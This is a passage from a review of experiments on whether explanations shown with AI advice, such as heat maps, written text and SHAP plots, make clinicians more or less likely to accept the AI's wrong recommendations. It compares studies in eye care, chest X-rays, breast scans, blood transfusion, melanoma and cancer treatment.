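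When shown the recommendation alone, 77% of the optometrists followed the wrong recommendation. With the list of features, 92% did, a significant increase (p = 0.02). With the scorecard, 85% did, which didn't differ significantly from either of the other figures.

Each set had four correct recommendations and one wrong one, so the published agreement rates also allow a rough estimate of how often the optometrists followed correct advice.

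| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | about 71% | 77% | 58% |
| With three features | about 75% | 92% | 60% |
| With scorecard | about 78% | 85% | 62% |

The list of features raised agreement with wrong advice by 15 points, but with right advice by only about four. Average accuracy was still slightly higher with the list than without it, although accuracy did not differ significantly among the three AI displays.

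The optometrists followed wrong advice more often than right advice under all three displays. The choice of cases probably explains this. The wrong recommendations came from cases that two models both got wrong, and in three out of four of these cases the AI recommended a referral that the patient's later history didn't justify. Without AI, the optometrists overstated the urgency in 49% of the cases where that was possible.

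Many of them would therefore have made the same mistake without the AI, so the 77% doesn't show how many people the AI misled. The increase to 92% is more informative, because the researchers randomly assigned the cases the AI got wrong to the displays.

That increase still amounts to about 13 more optometrists each accepting one AI mistake, and the AI was wrong in only four cases across the experiment. Gomez and colleagues urge caution because the effect was small and each display had only one wrong recommendation.

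The optometrists weren't most likely to accept the mistake with the scorecard, even though it gave much more information than the list, which showed the features but not how much each one counted. This suggests that more detail doesn't automatically produce more deference, but the difference could be chance, and the scorecard also came from a different type of model.

In another experiment, explanations had the opposite effect on radiologists. *AI can mislead radiologists*, an AuntMinnieEurope news report on a study by Pesapane and colleagues in *European Radiology*, reports that wrong advice drew radiologists away from the right answer in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%) when they saw the AI's advice second, and in 31 of 180 (17.2%) when saliency heat maps accompanied the advice. The heat maps also roughly halved automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically, to 17.8%.

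The true reduction may be smaller than these percentages suggest. The raw counts for advice seen second give an odds ratio of about 0.41, where 1 would mean no difference, but the researchers' adjusted estimate is 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). The reduction is still clear, and it occurred among both more and less experienced radiologists.

The two studies may conflict because their explanations differ in how well they expose a mistake. A radiologist can look at the region that a heat map highlights, and if she sees nothing abnormal there, she has a reason to doubt the advice. An optometrist who reads that a thin nerve fibre layer contributed to a recommendation will usually find that the layer is indeed thin, but confirming this does little to test whether the patient needs an urgent referral.

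But explanations on images don't reliably protect clinicians either. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *From model failure to system harm* summarises the study as finding that image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from following incorrect advice. A systematically biased model repeats the same kind of mistake for the same kind of patient, and explanations are supposed to expose such flaws. The explanations may have helped a little, but not enough for the study to detect.

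A 2021 experiment on choosing antidepressants was similarly discouraging. Nagendran and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. Nicolson and colleagues make the stronger claim that explanations for wrong predictions made treatment decisions worse.

The studies differ in so many ways that their results are hard to combine:

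| Study | Clinicians | Explanation | Share of advice that was wrong | Effect of adding the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 intensive care doctors | Five features | No agreed correct dose | No added influence on doses |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 clinicians | Heat maps with matching image parts | Depends on each clinician's own error | No significant change in reliance; individuals diverged |
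| Gaube and colleagues, head CT | 125 readers | Annotations | 20% | Less under-reliance |
| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-ray | 223 doctors | Annotations | None | Non-radiologists more accurate |
| Gomez and colleagues | 87 optometrists | Three features, or a scorecard | 20% | Wrong advice followed by 92% or 85%, against 77% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Radiologists | Saliency heat maps | Bias rates cover wrong advice only | Wrong advice followed about half as often |
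| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians | Image-based explanations | Systematically biased AI | No significant protection |

### Trust doesn't settle the matter

In the glaucoma study, the optometrists accepted wrong advice more often when they saw the list of features, but they trusted the AI about equally with and without explanations (p = 0.895). Trust ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. Only 2.3% of the optometrists preferred the AI's recommendation without an explanation, while 54% preferred the scorecard and 31% the list.

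Findings on trust are also mixed. Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 papers and found ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust in AI. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and in two the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. The search ended in March 2023, so the review leaves out most of the recent experiments.

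The ten studies also used quite different measures of trust. One used radiologists' confidence as a stand-in, and another had only two participants. The largest surveyed 295 doctors in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI's results comprehensible were more willing to use it. This link between two opinions doesn't show that adding an explanation would change either.

Naiseh and colleagues ran both of the studies that had varied results. In interviews and design sessions with 24 physicians and pharmacists in cancer care, the team identified two common problems in how participants handled explanations. Some skipped the explanations because they seemed redundant or too complex, or because reading them delayed the decision. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

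The team's later study, with 41 practitioners, compared several kinds of explanation for chemotherapy decisions. Participants were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when they came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. Participants found example-based explanations easier to understand than some of the other kinds, but this didn't change how competent they thought the system was.

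Skipping explanations is a particular concern for over-reliance, because a clinician who doesn't read an explanation can't use it to find a mistake but may still be reassured that the system gave one.

### Where a second explanation starts from

These studies don't support a general rule that a first explanation causes or prevents over-reliance. The wider literature is just as divided. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported positive results, but that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, especially where a study had only a few cases where the AI was wrong. The rest may come from differences in the explanations, the tasks and the people.

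This makes it risky to judge the effect of a second explanation by comparing it with one-explanation results from another study. If 92% of clinicians already follow wrong advice with one explanation, as in the glaucoma experiment, a second can add at most eight percentage points, so a small increase would be weak evidence of how persuasive it is. If the starting figure is 17%, a second explanation could raise it much more than it could lower it.

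## One explanation against two: the chest X-ray experiment

Kayser and colleagues tested what a second explanation adds by showing the same clinicians one explanation on some chest X-rays and two on others. The work won an Outstanding Paper Award in November 2024 at EMNLP, a major conference on language technology. No other published experiment seems to test the question as directly, and nobody appears to have repeated this one.

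When the AI was wrong, adding a heat map to a text explanation reduced over-reliance, but adding text to a heat map made little difference.

### How the experiment worked

The 85 participants ranged from medical students to trainee radiologists, mostly from the UK and Romania. Kayser (2025) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, that 223 people filled in a screening form and only those who scored at least eight out of 12 on a test with three X-rays could take part. He says the team excluded practising radiologists because it wanted people who knew enough to disagree with the AI but would still pay attention to it.

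Each participant read 80 different X-rays, 20 with each of the four displays (no explanation, heat map, text or both). Across the group, every image appeared equally often with each display, so no display had easier images than another.

For each case, participants saw the X-ray, a line about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia or atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung). They then marked the finding "Not present", "Maybe present" or "Definitely present". The last two answers counted as agreeing with the AI.

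The AI always suggested that a finding was present, so wrong advice was always a false alarm and the correct response to it was "Not present". A fall of one percentage point in accuracy on wrong advice is therefore the same as a rise of one percentage point in the over-reliance rate. For the same reason, the experiment can't show what happens when an AI misses a disease.

One image classifier produced all the advice, although participants believed they were using four AI systems, each with its own name and colour. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, and the text came from a language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports. The language model wrote its explanation after the classifier had chosen a finding, so if the classifier wrongly chose pneumonia, the language model still wrote a justification for pneumonia.

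Three radiologists judged the advice and rated the explanations for 160 cases. When the advice was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation picked out findings that would be relevant to that advice. Kayser and colleagues then selected 80 of the cases, in which the advice was right 70% of the time and the explanations ranged widely in quality.

The team showed each participant the four displays in a random order, with mandatory three-minute breaks between them. In early pilots, participants increasingly agreed with the AI as the session went on, which Kayser attributes mainly to tiredness and falling motivation. The team then offered to double the payment of the top 20% of performers, and the increase no longer appeared in the main study. Without that change, fatigue might have accounted for some of the over-reliance.

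Kayser chose not to ask participants for a first diagnosis because he wanted them to engage with the AI, and he cites evidence that showing the advice straight away increases reliance. Over-reliance might therefore be lower if doctors gave their own opinion first, although this should affect the overall level more than the comparison between displays.

Kayser and colleagues analysed the answers with a regression model that estimates the chance of a correct response:

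Log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + advice + display + (display × advice) + (display × explanation correctness) + (display × explanation correctness × advice) + participant + image

The terms in brackets let the effect of each display depend on whether the advice is right and how correct the explanation is. The last two terms account for differences in participants' skill and in the difficulty of the images. The variation between images was about five times as large as the variation between participants (0.295 against 0.059), so accuracy depended much more on the X-ray than on who was reading it. The differences in accuracy below are predictions from this model, not raw counts.

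### What happened when the AI was wrong

Accuracy differed significantly between the displays only when the researchers separated right advice from wrong.

When the AI's advice was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 percentage points lower than with both explanations and 6.2 points lower than with the heat map alone (p < .05 for each). A difference of 7.3 points means that, in about 510 responses to wrong advice, participants accepted roughly 37 more findings of a disease the patient didn't have, or less than half a mistake per person.

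Participants also agreed with the AI more often overall when they saw text alone: 67.3% of the time, against an average of 63.8% for the other three displays. This helps explain why overall accuracy didn't fall. If text made people accept wrong advice six points more often than the other displays did, that would account for 1.8 of the 3.5 extra points of agreement, because 30% of the advice was wrong. The other 1.7 points would come from right advice, which participants would have followed about 2.4 points more often. Overall accuracy would then barely change, since it would lose 1.8 points from wrong advice and gain 1.7 from right advice.

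This is only a rough reconstruction, but it shows how much the result depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, text would have raised overall accuracy by about 1.5 points while causing just as much over-reliance on each wrong suggestion.

Kayser writes in the abstract of his thesis that clinicians' over-reliance on text led to "a higher number of diagnostic errors". That is true of the cases where the AI was wrong, but not of the experiment as a whole, where the difference was not significant.

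### Adding a map is different from adding text

There are two ways to arrive at the display with both explanations, and they had different effects on wrong advice:

| Change to the display | Change in accuracy on wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Map added to text | +7.3 points (p < .05) |
| Text added to map | about +1 point (7.3 − 6.2) |

The second figure is arithmetic on the two published differences, and Kayser and colleagues don't report a test of it. Still, if more explanations were enough to cause over-reliance, both changes should have lowered accuracy when the advice was wrong, but neither appears to have done so.

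The estimated effect of adding text to a heat map is small but very uncertain, and the experiment could have missed an increase in over-reliance of several points. The published p-values imply that the standard errors of the two reported differences were no more than about 3 to 4 points. If the standard error of this comparison was 3 points, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to +7.

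Heat maps came first in medical imaging, and many developers can now add text to them. The experiment is somewhat reassuring about that change, but its clearest result supports adding a heat map to a system that already displays text, perhaps because the map shows the doctor where to look on the image.

We know less about how two explanations compare with none when the AI is wrong. Kayser and colleagues plot accuracy on wrong advice for all four displays in an appendix, but they don't state the difference between the combined display and advice alone in the body of the paper. The published numbers show that both explanations together were safer than a text explanation alone, but not that they were safer than no explanation. We also can't use them to calculate the interaction in the two-by-two design for wrong advice.

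### When the explanation is better or worse than the advice

Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations for each display into a more correct half and a less correct half. Combining this with whether the advice was right gives four pairings, which the paper illustrates with one case each:

| Pairing | Advice | Explanation | The paper's case | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Less correct | AI wrongly suggests atelectasis | More accurate than with advice alone |
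| Confusing | Right | Less correct | AI correctly suggests aspiration (inhaled food or fluid) | Less accurate than with advice alone |
| Misleading | Wrong | More correct | AI wrongly suggests alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) | More likely to agree with the mistake |
| Convincing | Right | More correct | AI correctly suggests pneumonia | Highly accurate, especially with text |

In the atelectasis case, the explanations were so poor that they helped participants notice that the AI was wrong. The haemorrhage case is more worrying, because an explanation can contain true observations and still support a false conclusion. Explanations with better clinical content could therefore increase over-reliance if the AI's advice didn't improve too.

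Written explanations were particularly persuasive in misleading cases. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a comparatively correct written explanation than when it came with none (p < .05).

The same tendency helped them in confusing cases, where the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with the map and 5.7 points higher than with both (p < .05 for each). Participants seem to have kept agreeing with the AI despite the flaws in the text, which was the right decision in these cases. Adding a map to text made people less willing to accept wrong advice, but it had the drawback of also making them less willing to accept right advice with a poor explanation.

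These results suggest that participants paid less attention to whether the text was correct than to whether the map was. Kayser and colleagues found that the correctness of an explanation affected decisions less when participants saw only text than when they saw a map, alone or with text. If people agree with text more or less regardless of what it says, better text won't help them much in catching mistakes.

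### When two explanations helped most

The strongest evidence for two explanations comes from the revealing and convincing cases together, in which the explanation matched the advice in quality. In these aligned cases, accuracy with both explanations was 6.3 points higher than with none (p < .005), 7.1 points higher than with text alone (p < .005) and 4.5 points higher than with the map alone (p < .05).

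Kayser and colleagues report a predicted accuracy of 76.5% with text alone in these cases. The published differences imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with the map and 84% with both. Text alone gave slightly lower accuracy than no explanation, but adding text to the map raised accuracy by 4.5 points. The interaction is therefore about +5 points, although Kayser and colleagues don't report a test of it. They interpret the gain as a sign that participants could combine information from the map and the text.

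The paper also gives the gain from the combined display in aligned cases as 4.3 points and doesn't explain why this differs from 6.3. The smaller figure would still favour two explanations over none.

When the explanation and the advice didn't match, visual explanations tended to make participants less accurate than the advice alone. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points with the map (p < .05) and by 3.9 points with both explanations (p = .06). Text explanations alone showed no such effect, presumably because their gains in confusing cases offset their losses in misleading ones.

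Whether a second explanation helps therefore depends on how often the explanations' correctness matches that of the advice. Taken at face value, the estimates of +6.3 and −3.9 imply that the combined display would improve accuracy if more than about 38% of cases were aligned. Ordinary use might easily meet that threshold, because wrong advice usually comes with less correct explanations. But Kayser and colleagues deliberately chose cases with an even spread of explanation quality, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often the two would match in a hospital. A developer would need to measure that for its own system.

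The doctor can't solve this problem by choosing when to look at the explanations, because she can't tell whether a case is convincing or misleading without already knowing whether the advice is right.

Another reason for caution about the aligned results is that the radiologists rated the map, the text and the combination separately, so the same X-ray could be aligned for one display and not for another. For advice alone, which had no explanation to rate, the researchers used the average rating of the other three. Comparisons between displays in the aligned cases may therefore partly reflect differences between the X-rays. The comparisons over all wrong advice don't have this problem, because every display used the same wrong cases.

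### Reading time and preferences

Participants spent an average of 36.0 seconds on each case with no explanation, 39.6 with the map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Adding text to the map significantly increased the time per case, by 3.5 seconds. Adding the map to text increased it by only 0.3 seconds, which wasn't significant, so the lower over-reliance with both explanations didn't require much more time.

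Some of the increase in time over advice alone may not have come from reading, because whenever there was an explanation, participants also had to rate how useful it was. The time they took did not depend significantly on whether the explanation was correct, so they don't seem to have spent longer examining the incorrect ones.

Their preferences were a bad guide to safety. At the end of the study, participants ranked the four displays, with 1 as the best:

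| Display | Average rank | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% |
| Both | 2.05 | 40.0% |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 14.4% |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 6.7% |

The clinicians liked the heat map least, although they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes with it than with text. They also judged the AI to be 17% less accurate on average with heat maps than with text, although its accuracy was the same. A hospital that asked its doctors to choose between heat maps alone and text alone would probably end up with text, which caused more over-reliance.

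This difference in perceived accuracy complicates the main result. Participants thought each display belonged to a different AI, so they may have followed the text more often because they had formed a better opinion of that system as a whole. In practice, a hospital would usually add a second explanation to software its doctors already knew, and the change might affect them less.

Heat maps did seem useful as a warning. When participants correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated heat maps as more useful the less correct the maps were. Kayser and colleagues take this to support the idea that an incoherent map can help people see that a prediction is false. They found no such pattern for text or for the combined display.

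### How firm the findings are

Kayser and colleagues preregistered their study and ran pilots to estimate the sample size they needed. Both steps make the results more credible, but the number of comparisons is a concern. They planned to compare every pair of displays over all cases (6 comparisons), then separately for right and wrong advice (12), and then for each of the four pairings (24), for a total of 42. If the displays had no effect, about two of these comparisons would be expected to reach p < .05 by chance.

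In an appendix, Kayser and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. They report that the advantage of two explanations in aligned cases remains significant but that some other effects do not, and the text doesn't list which. The over-reliance results, reported only as p < .05, are more vulnerable to this correction than the gains over text and over no explanation in aligned cases, which had p < .005.

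The paper's best-known finding, that text explanations cause over-reliance, may be less secure than its finding that two explanations can help. Neither finding supports the idea that clinicians are more likely to accept the AI's mistakes when shown two explanations instead of one.

The small number of images with wrong advice is a more basic limit. There were only about 24, and the misleading pairing covers at most some of them. For some of the 24, it may also be debatable whether the advice was wrong. The radiologists agreed only moderately on whether findings were present (their pairwise kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, were between 0.45 and 0.50), although the team had removed cases in which one radiologist chose "Not present" and another chose "Definitely present". A participant who answered "Maybe present" to a borderline image would count as over-relying on the AI even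 if one of the three radiologists had given the same answer.

The results also come from one model and one task. The model, whose design the team had published in 2022, wrote short, report-like text explanations. In his thesis, Kayser describes newer models whose explanations scored higher on automated measures of text quality. Doctors might find longer and more fluent explanations more persuasive, or they might find more in them to check, and we can't tell which from this experiment. It was also a single online session of about an hour, so it doesn't show whether people would learn over several months to be more careful with the text.

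### The nearest later studies

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians about written, visual and combined explanations for medical images. The physicians rated a written report combined with a box around the abnormality best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Half of them trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. The ratings are evidence that physicians like having both explanations, but the figure for false diagnoses covers all the methods together, so it can't show whether adding a second explanation made physicians more or less likely to trust a false diagnosis.

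Mishra and colleagues measured behaviour in their used-car experiment, but their participants were not clinicians. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant (p = .515). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.69 to 1.20, corresponds to a rejection rate of about 32% to 44% with explanations, compared with 40% without them. The result is therefore compatible both with text having no effect and with harm as large as Kayser and colleagues found in the X-ray experiment.

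## Other studies that add explanations in layers or bundles

Apart from the chest X-ray experiment, the studies relevant to the amount of explanation either build up a display in layers or add two explanations at once. Clinicians prescribing blood products followed an AI more closely when a written explanation was added to a SHAP plot. Clinicians reading breast scans did not agree with an AI more as more information was added to its display, and they became less accurate. Neither comparison separates correct AI advice from incorrect advice. An experiment that did separate them asked non-clinicians to identify birds. Participants who saw two explanations abandoned correct answers most often, but the difference between seeing two explanations and seeing one could be due to chance.

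### A written explanation on top of a SHAP plot

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested AI advice on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read short written cases, made a decision, saw the advice and decided again. Each participant saw six cases with each of three displays, and the order of the displays varied between participants so that practice and tiredness shouldn't favour any one of them.

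This study tested adding one explanation method to another, although its title suggests a direct comparison of two kinds of explanation. The three displays showed the result alone, the result with a SHAP plot, and the result with the SHAP plot and a written clinical interpretation.

Participants moved further towards the AI's answer with each addition. Their average weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to that answer that they moved, was about 0.50 with the result alone, 0.61 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP and text. The written explanation added about as much as the SHAP plot had. The pattern varied between groups:

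| Group | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and text | p (any difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |

Faculty, the most senior group, gave the result the least weight when it came without an explanation, but they gave it as much weight as residents did once they saw both explanations.

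In the surgical departments, weight of advice did not change significantly, but the average trust score rose from 25.1 to 30.9 (p < 0.001). Researchers using only a trust questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations worked about as well on surgeons as on everyone else.

The extra text didn't seem to burden participants. They rated the system's unnecessary complexity at just under 2 out of 5 with all three displays, and the overall usability score rose from 60.3 without SHAP to 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with both SHAP and text.

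This is fairly good evidence that a second explanation can increase reliance. It would be stronger with a fourth display showing the text without the SHAP plot, because the text might have had the same effect on its own.

The higher weight of advice isn't evidence of over-reliance, though. Suppose a surgeon would order two units of blood and the AI suggests six. At the average weights, she would order 4.0 units after seeing the result alone, 4.4 with SHAP and 4.9 with SHAP and text. Adding the text brings her closer to the right order if the patient needs six units and takes her further from it if the patient needs two, but her weight of advice is 0.73 in both cases.

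### Four layers on a breast scan

In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Olya Rezaeian and two co-authors report an experiment in which 28 clinicians, 17 of them radiologists, classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images without AI, then ten more at each of four steps. The first step showed only the AI's classification. The second added a probability for each of the three classes, the third added the location of the suspected tumour, and the fourth added separate markings for high-confidence and low-confidence areas.

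Of these layers, only the location comes close to being an explanation, so the experiment never puts two explanation methods side by side.

Clinicians rated their agreement with each suggestion on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a rating above neutral as accepting the AI's diagnosis, and asked anyone who rated it below neutral for a diagnosis of their own. Their statistical model gives these averages, with an asterisk for a significant difference (p < 0.05) from the classification alone:

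| Display | Accuracy | Agreement | Trust | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification alone | 73.6% | 3.22 | 3.03 | 3.18 |
| Probabilities added | 74.1% | 3.17 | 2.98 | 2.89 |
| Location added | 66.3%* | 3.26 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| Confidence levels added | 66.8%* | 3.08* | 2.89 | 2.72* |

Accuracy was higher with any of these displays than without AI, but it fell by about seven points when the display included the location. With the fullest display, clinicians also agreed with the AI less, found it harder to understand and took longer. The researchers concluded that the simplest of the four designs would be best.

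Clinicians didn't agree with the AI more often when given extra layers of explanation, which is evidence that the layers didn't make them more deferential. But they could have accepted more of the AI's mistakes and rejected more of its correct answers, which would lower accuracy without changing average agreement much. The published results don't report agreement or accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice, so they can't confirm this or rule it out.

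Clinicians also showed signs of under-reliance. The AI was right 81% of the time in testing. If it was as accurate on the images in the experiment, clinicians would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion than they did with any of the displays. In that case, they lost more right answers than they gained by disagreeing with it.

The fixed order makes the fall in accuracy hard to interpret. Everyone saw the location after the probabilities, and saw the confidence levels last, so each display always came at the same point in the session. Practice could raise accuracy over time, and tiredness could lower it. Either could also change agreement, as tiredness seems to have done in the pilots for the X-ray experiment.

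The choice of images is an even bigger problem. Each step used ten images, so one extra AI mistake lowers the AI's accuracy by ten percentage points, which is more than the whole fall in the clinicians' accuracy. If the images with tumour locations were slightly harder, the location markings may have done no harm.

The team has since published two more papers. Both also report on 28 clinicians, apparently the same ones, so they aren't independent replications. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) compared the effects of high and low AI confidence scores. High scores raised trust and led to over-reliance, which reduced diagnostic accuracy. Low scores reduced trust and agreement and made clinicians take longer to diagnose.

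Rezaeian and colleagues found that clinicians respond to the value of the score, and respond too strongly when it is high. This is the most direct finding on over-reliance in the three papers, but it has little to do with the amount of explanation, since a display reading "95%" contains no more information than one reading "55%".

The other paper, *Clinician perspectives on trust and adoption of AI in breast cancer diagnosis* (Rezaeian, Ghorbanichemazkati and colleagues, 2026), adds interviews with 11 of the 28. It reports that "information richness" was one of the main predictors of trust, but that adding explanation features did not significantly increase trust or performance. One possible way to reconcile these findings is that people who felt well informed trusted the AI more, but the added features didn't make many of them feel better informed.

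### Layers of information about the model

A display can also add information about the model as a whole, such as who was in its training data. Developers may offer this, like an explanation, to help clinicians judge whether to follow the AI, although it doesn't explain a particular piece of advice.

In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) studied 32 physicians, 29 of them still in training. The physicians chose between two treatments, labeled only "red" and "blue", for a man with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells. The researchers varied his health to make 12 versions of the case. For each version, the physicians first saw results from a simulated clinical trial, which always showed longer survival with red. They then saw a simulated model's predictions for this patient, followed by information about the model's performance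 and whether its training data included similar patients. They chose a treatment after each layer of information.

In a case where the model's predictions matched the trial, all 32 physicians chose red both before and after seeing the predictions, so being asked again evidently wasn't enough to change their answers. But before they knew anything about the model's quality, 66% switched to blue in a case where the model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 88% switched in another where it also predicted worse side effects from red.

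In the most troubling case, the patient was too ill to have qualified for the trial, and his kidney disease made him unlike anyone in the model's training data. After seeing the predictions, 23 of the 32 physicians switched treatment. When they then learned about the gap in the training data, their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again.

Six physicians discussed this case in interviews, and some took the warning as reassurance. One saw it as a disclaimer and "not a big deal", since the model had performed well overall. Another felt more confident because the model was "being honest about it". Six people are too few to show how common this reaction is, but it suggests that disclosing a model's limits may not make users more careful.

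The warning had more influence in a similar case where the model predicted worse side effects from blue. Nine physicians changed their choice after learning about the training data, though this result is no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Perhaps a warning matters more when the prediction is already mixed.

Three of the cases had one more layer, which gave the result of testing whether the model could reproduce the trial's findings in a comparable group of patients. Physicians appropriately became more confident when the model passed the test and less confident when it failed. But 20 of the 32 could not correctly describe the test. They were responding to the result, much as they might respond to a confidence score.

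Hussain and colleagues interpret the early switching as a tendency towards automation bias. They may be right, but the study had no correct treatment, so we can't tell how many of the switches were mistakes. A personalised prediction could reasonably outweigh the trial results for a patient the trial would have excluded. One interviewee said the case with the training-data gap had "no good, right answer". The display also labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the model's predictions "Patient Level", which the researchers acknowledge may have made the model seem more relevant.

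### Text and marked regions in one bundle

The melanoma studies compare no explanation with a full bundle, without testing the steps in between. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains its diagnosis with text and marked regions of the skin lesion. Dermatologists were significantly more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more with these explanations than when the AI gave only a diagnosis. The study also assessed diagnostic accuracy, but its abstract reports improvements over plain AI only in trust and confidence.

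An eye-tracking study the following year, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles). Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles diagnosed correctly, was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations than with plain AI. For someone reading eight melanomas and eight moles, that is a little less than half an extra image diagnosed correctly.

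Neither comparison can show what the text contributes once the marked regions are there, or the other way round. Using the interaction from the two-by-two design, the effect of the whole bundle is:

Both − neither = effect of text alone + effect of regions alone + interaction

A bundle of explanations can help on average even if one part of it does harm. The eye-tracking study estimates a total effect of 2.8 points, but many combinations of effects would produce that total. The regions might account for all of it and the text for none. Or the regions might add five points while the text takes away 2.2, in which case the hospital would do better to remove the text.

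The gain in balanced accuracy also combines cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it doesn't show whether dermatologists accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes. In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists fixated on the image more often when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex, which suggests they looked more closely in those cases. That is reassuring when a dermatologist already has doubts, but when she makes the same mistake as the AI, she has no disagreement to prompt a closer look.

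### Two explanations and wrong advice, outside medicine

Casolin and colleagues used all four displays of the two-by-two design, although their 274 participants were mostly students, with some online workers, and the task was to name a bird's species. Each person saw only one type of display. The AI either gave no explanation, highlighted the features that mattered most (using SHAP), showed two similar birds from its training images, or showed the two similar birds with their features highlighted.

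Participants named the bird, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in seven of the 12 trials. The middle columns below show Schemmer and colleagues' two rates. The second is reversed, so it shows how often participants gave up a right answer instead of how often they kept one.

| Display | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer given up | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
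| No explanation | 41.1% | 11.2% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 16.3% | 65.5% |
| Similar examples | 49.0% | 20.7% | 65.4% |
| Examples with highlighted features | 50.4% | 27.3% | 63.4% |

The share of right answers that people gave up was lowest with no explanation and highest with both, as a sceptic of explanations would predict. Highlighting features raised it by 5.1 percentage points without examples and by 6.6 points with them, an interaction of only +1.5 points. On these figures, the two explanations together mislead people about as much as their separate effects would suggest.

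Casolin and colleagues found too little evidence to say that the combined display differed from examples alone. If the four groups were about the same size, the 6.6-point difference in right answers given up has a rough 95% confidence interval from 4 points fewer to 17 points more. Each person also saw wrong advice only five times.

In the experiment, people who saw examples, with or without highlighting, were more likely to give up a right answer than those who saw no explanation, and more likely to correct a wrong one than those who saw only highlighted features. Examples apparently made people more willing to follow the AI in general. The kind of explanation therefore mattered, but the effect of the number of explanations remains uncertain.

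In a follow-up task, participants had to guess the AI's answer from its explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and its explanation was high quality, participants shown examples guessed its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than those shown highlighted features. But being better at predicting the AI's answer didn't help them notice that the answer was wrong.

The combined display also differed from a typical second explanation because the researchers designed it to present the same information in another way. They suspect that it overloaded people, and they contrast it with earlier work by Robbemond and colleagues, in which explanations that combined different forms of presentation improved decisions. A radiology display with text and a heat map is closer to that earlier work, since the text can name a finding while the heat map only shows where it is.

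### The studies side by side

| Study | Participants | What was added | Effect on agreement | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | 63 surgeons and physicians | Clinical text, to a SHAP plot | Weight of advice rose from about 0.61 to 0.73 | Weight of advice can't show this |
| *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* | 28 clinicians | Probabilities, then tumour location, then confidence levels | No rise; slightly lower with the fullest display | Not separated from right advice |
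| Hussain and colleagues | 32 physicians | Model predictions, to trial data; then information about the model | Many switched to the model's side; a warning about training data reversed few choices in one case | No correct treatment to score against |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Dermatologists | Text and marked regions together | Trust and confidence rose; neither measures agreement | Unclear |
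| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists | Detailed explanations, as a bundle | Balanced accuracy rose 2.8 points; this doesn't measure agreement | Unclear |
| Casolin and colleagues | 274 non-clinicians | Highlighted features, to similar examples | Wrong answers corrected: 49.0% to 50.4% | Right answers given up: 20.7% to 27.3%, not a clear difference |

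## Why written explanations persuade, and whom

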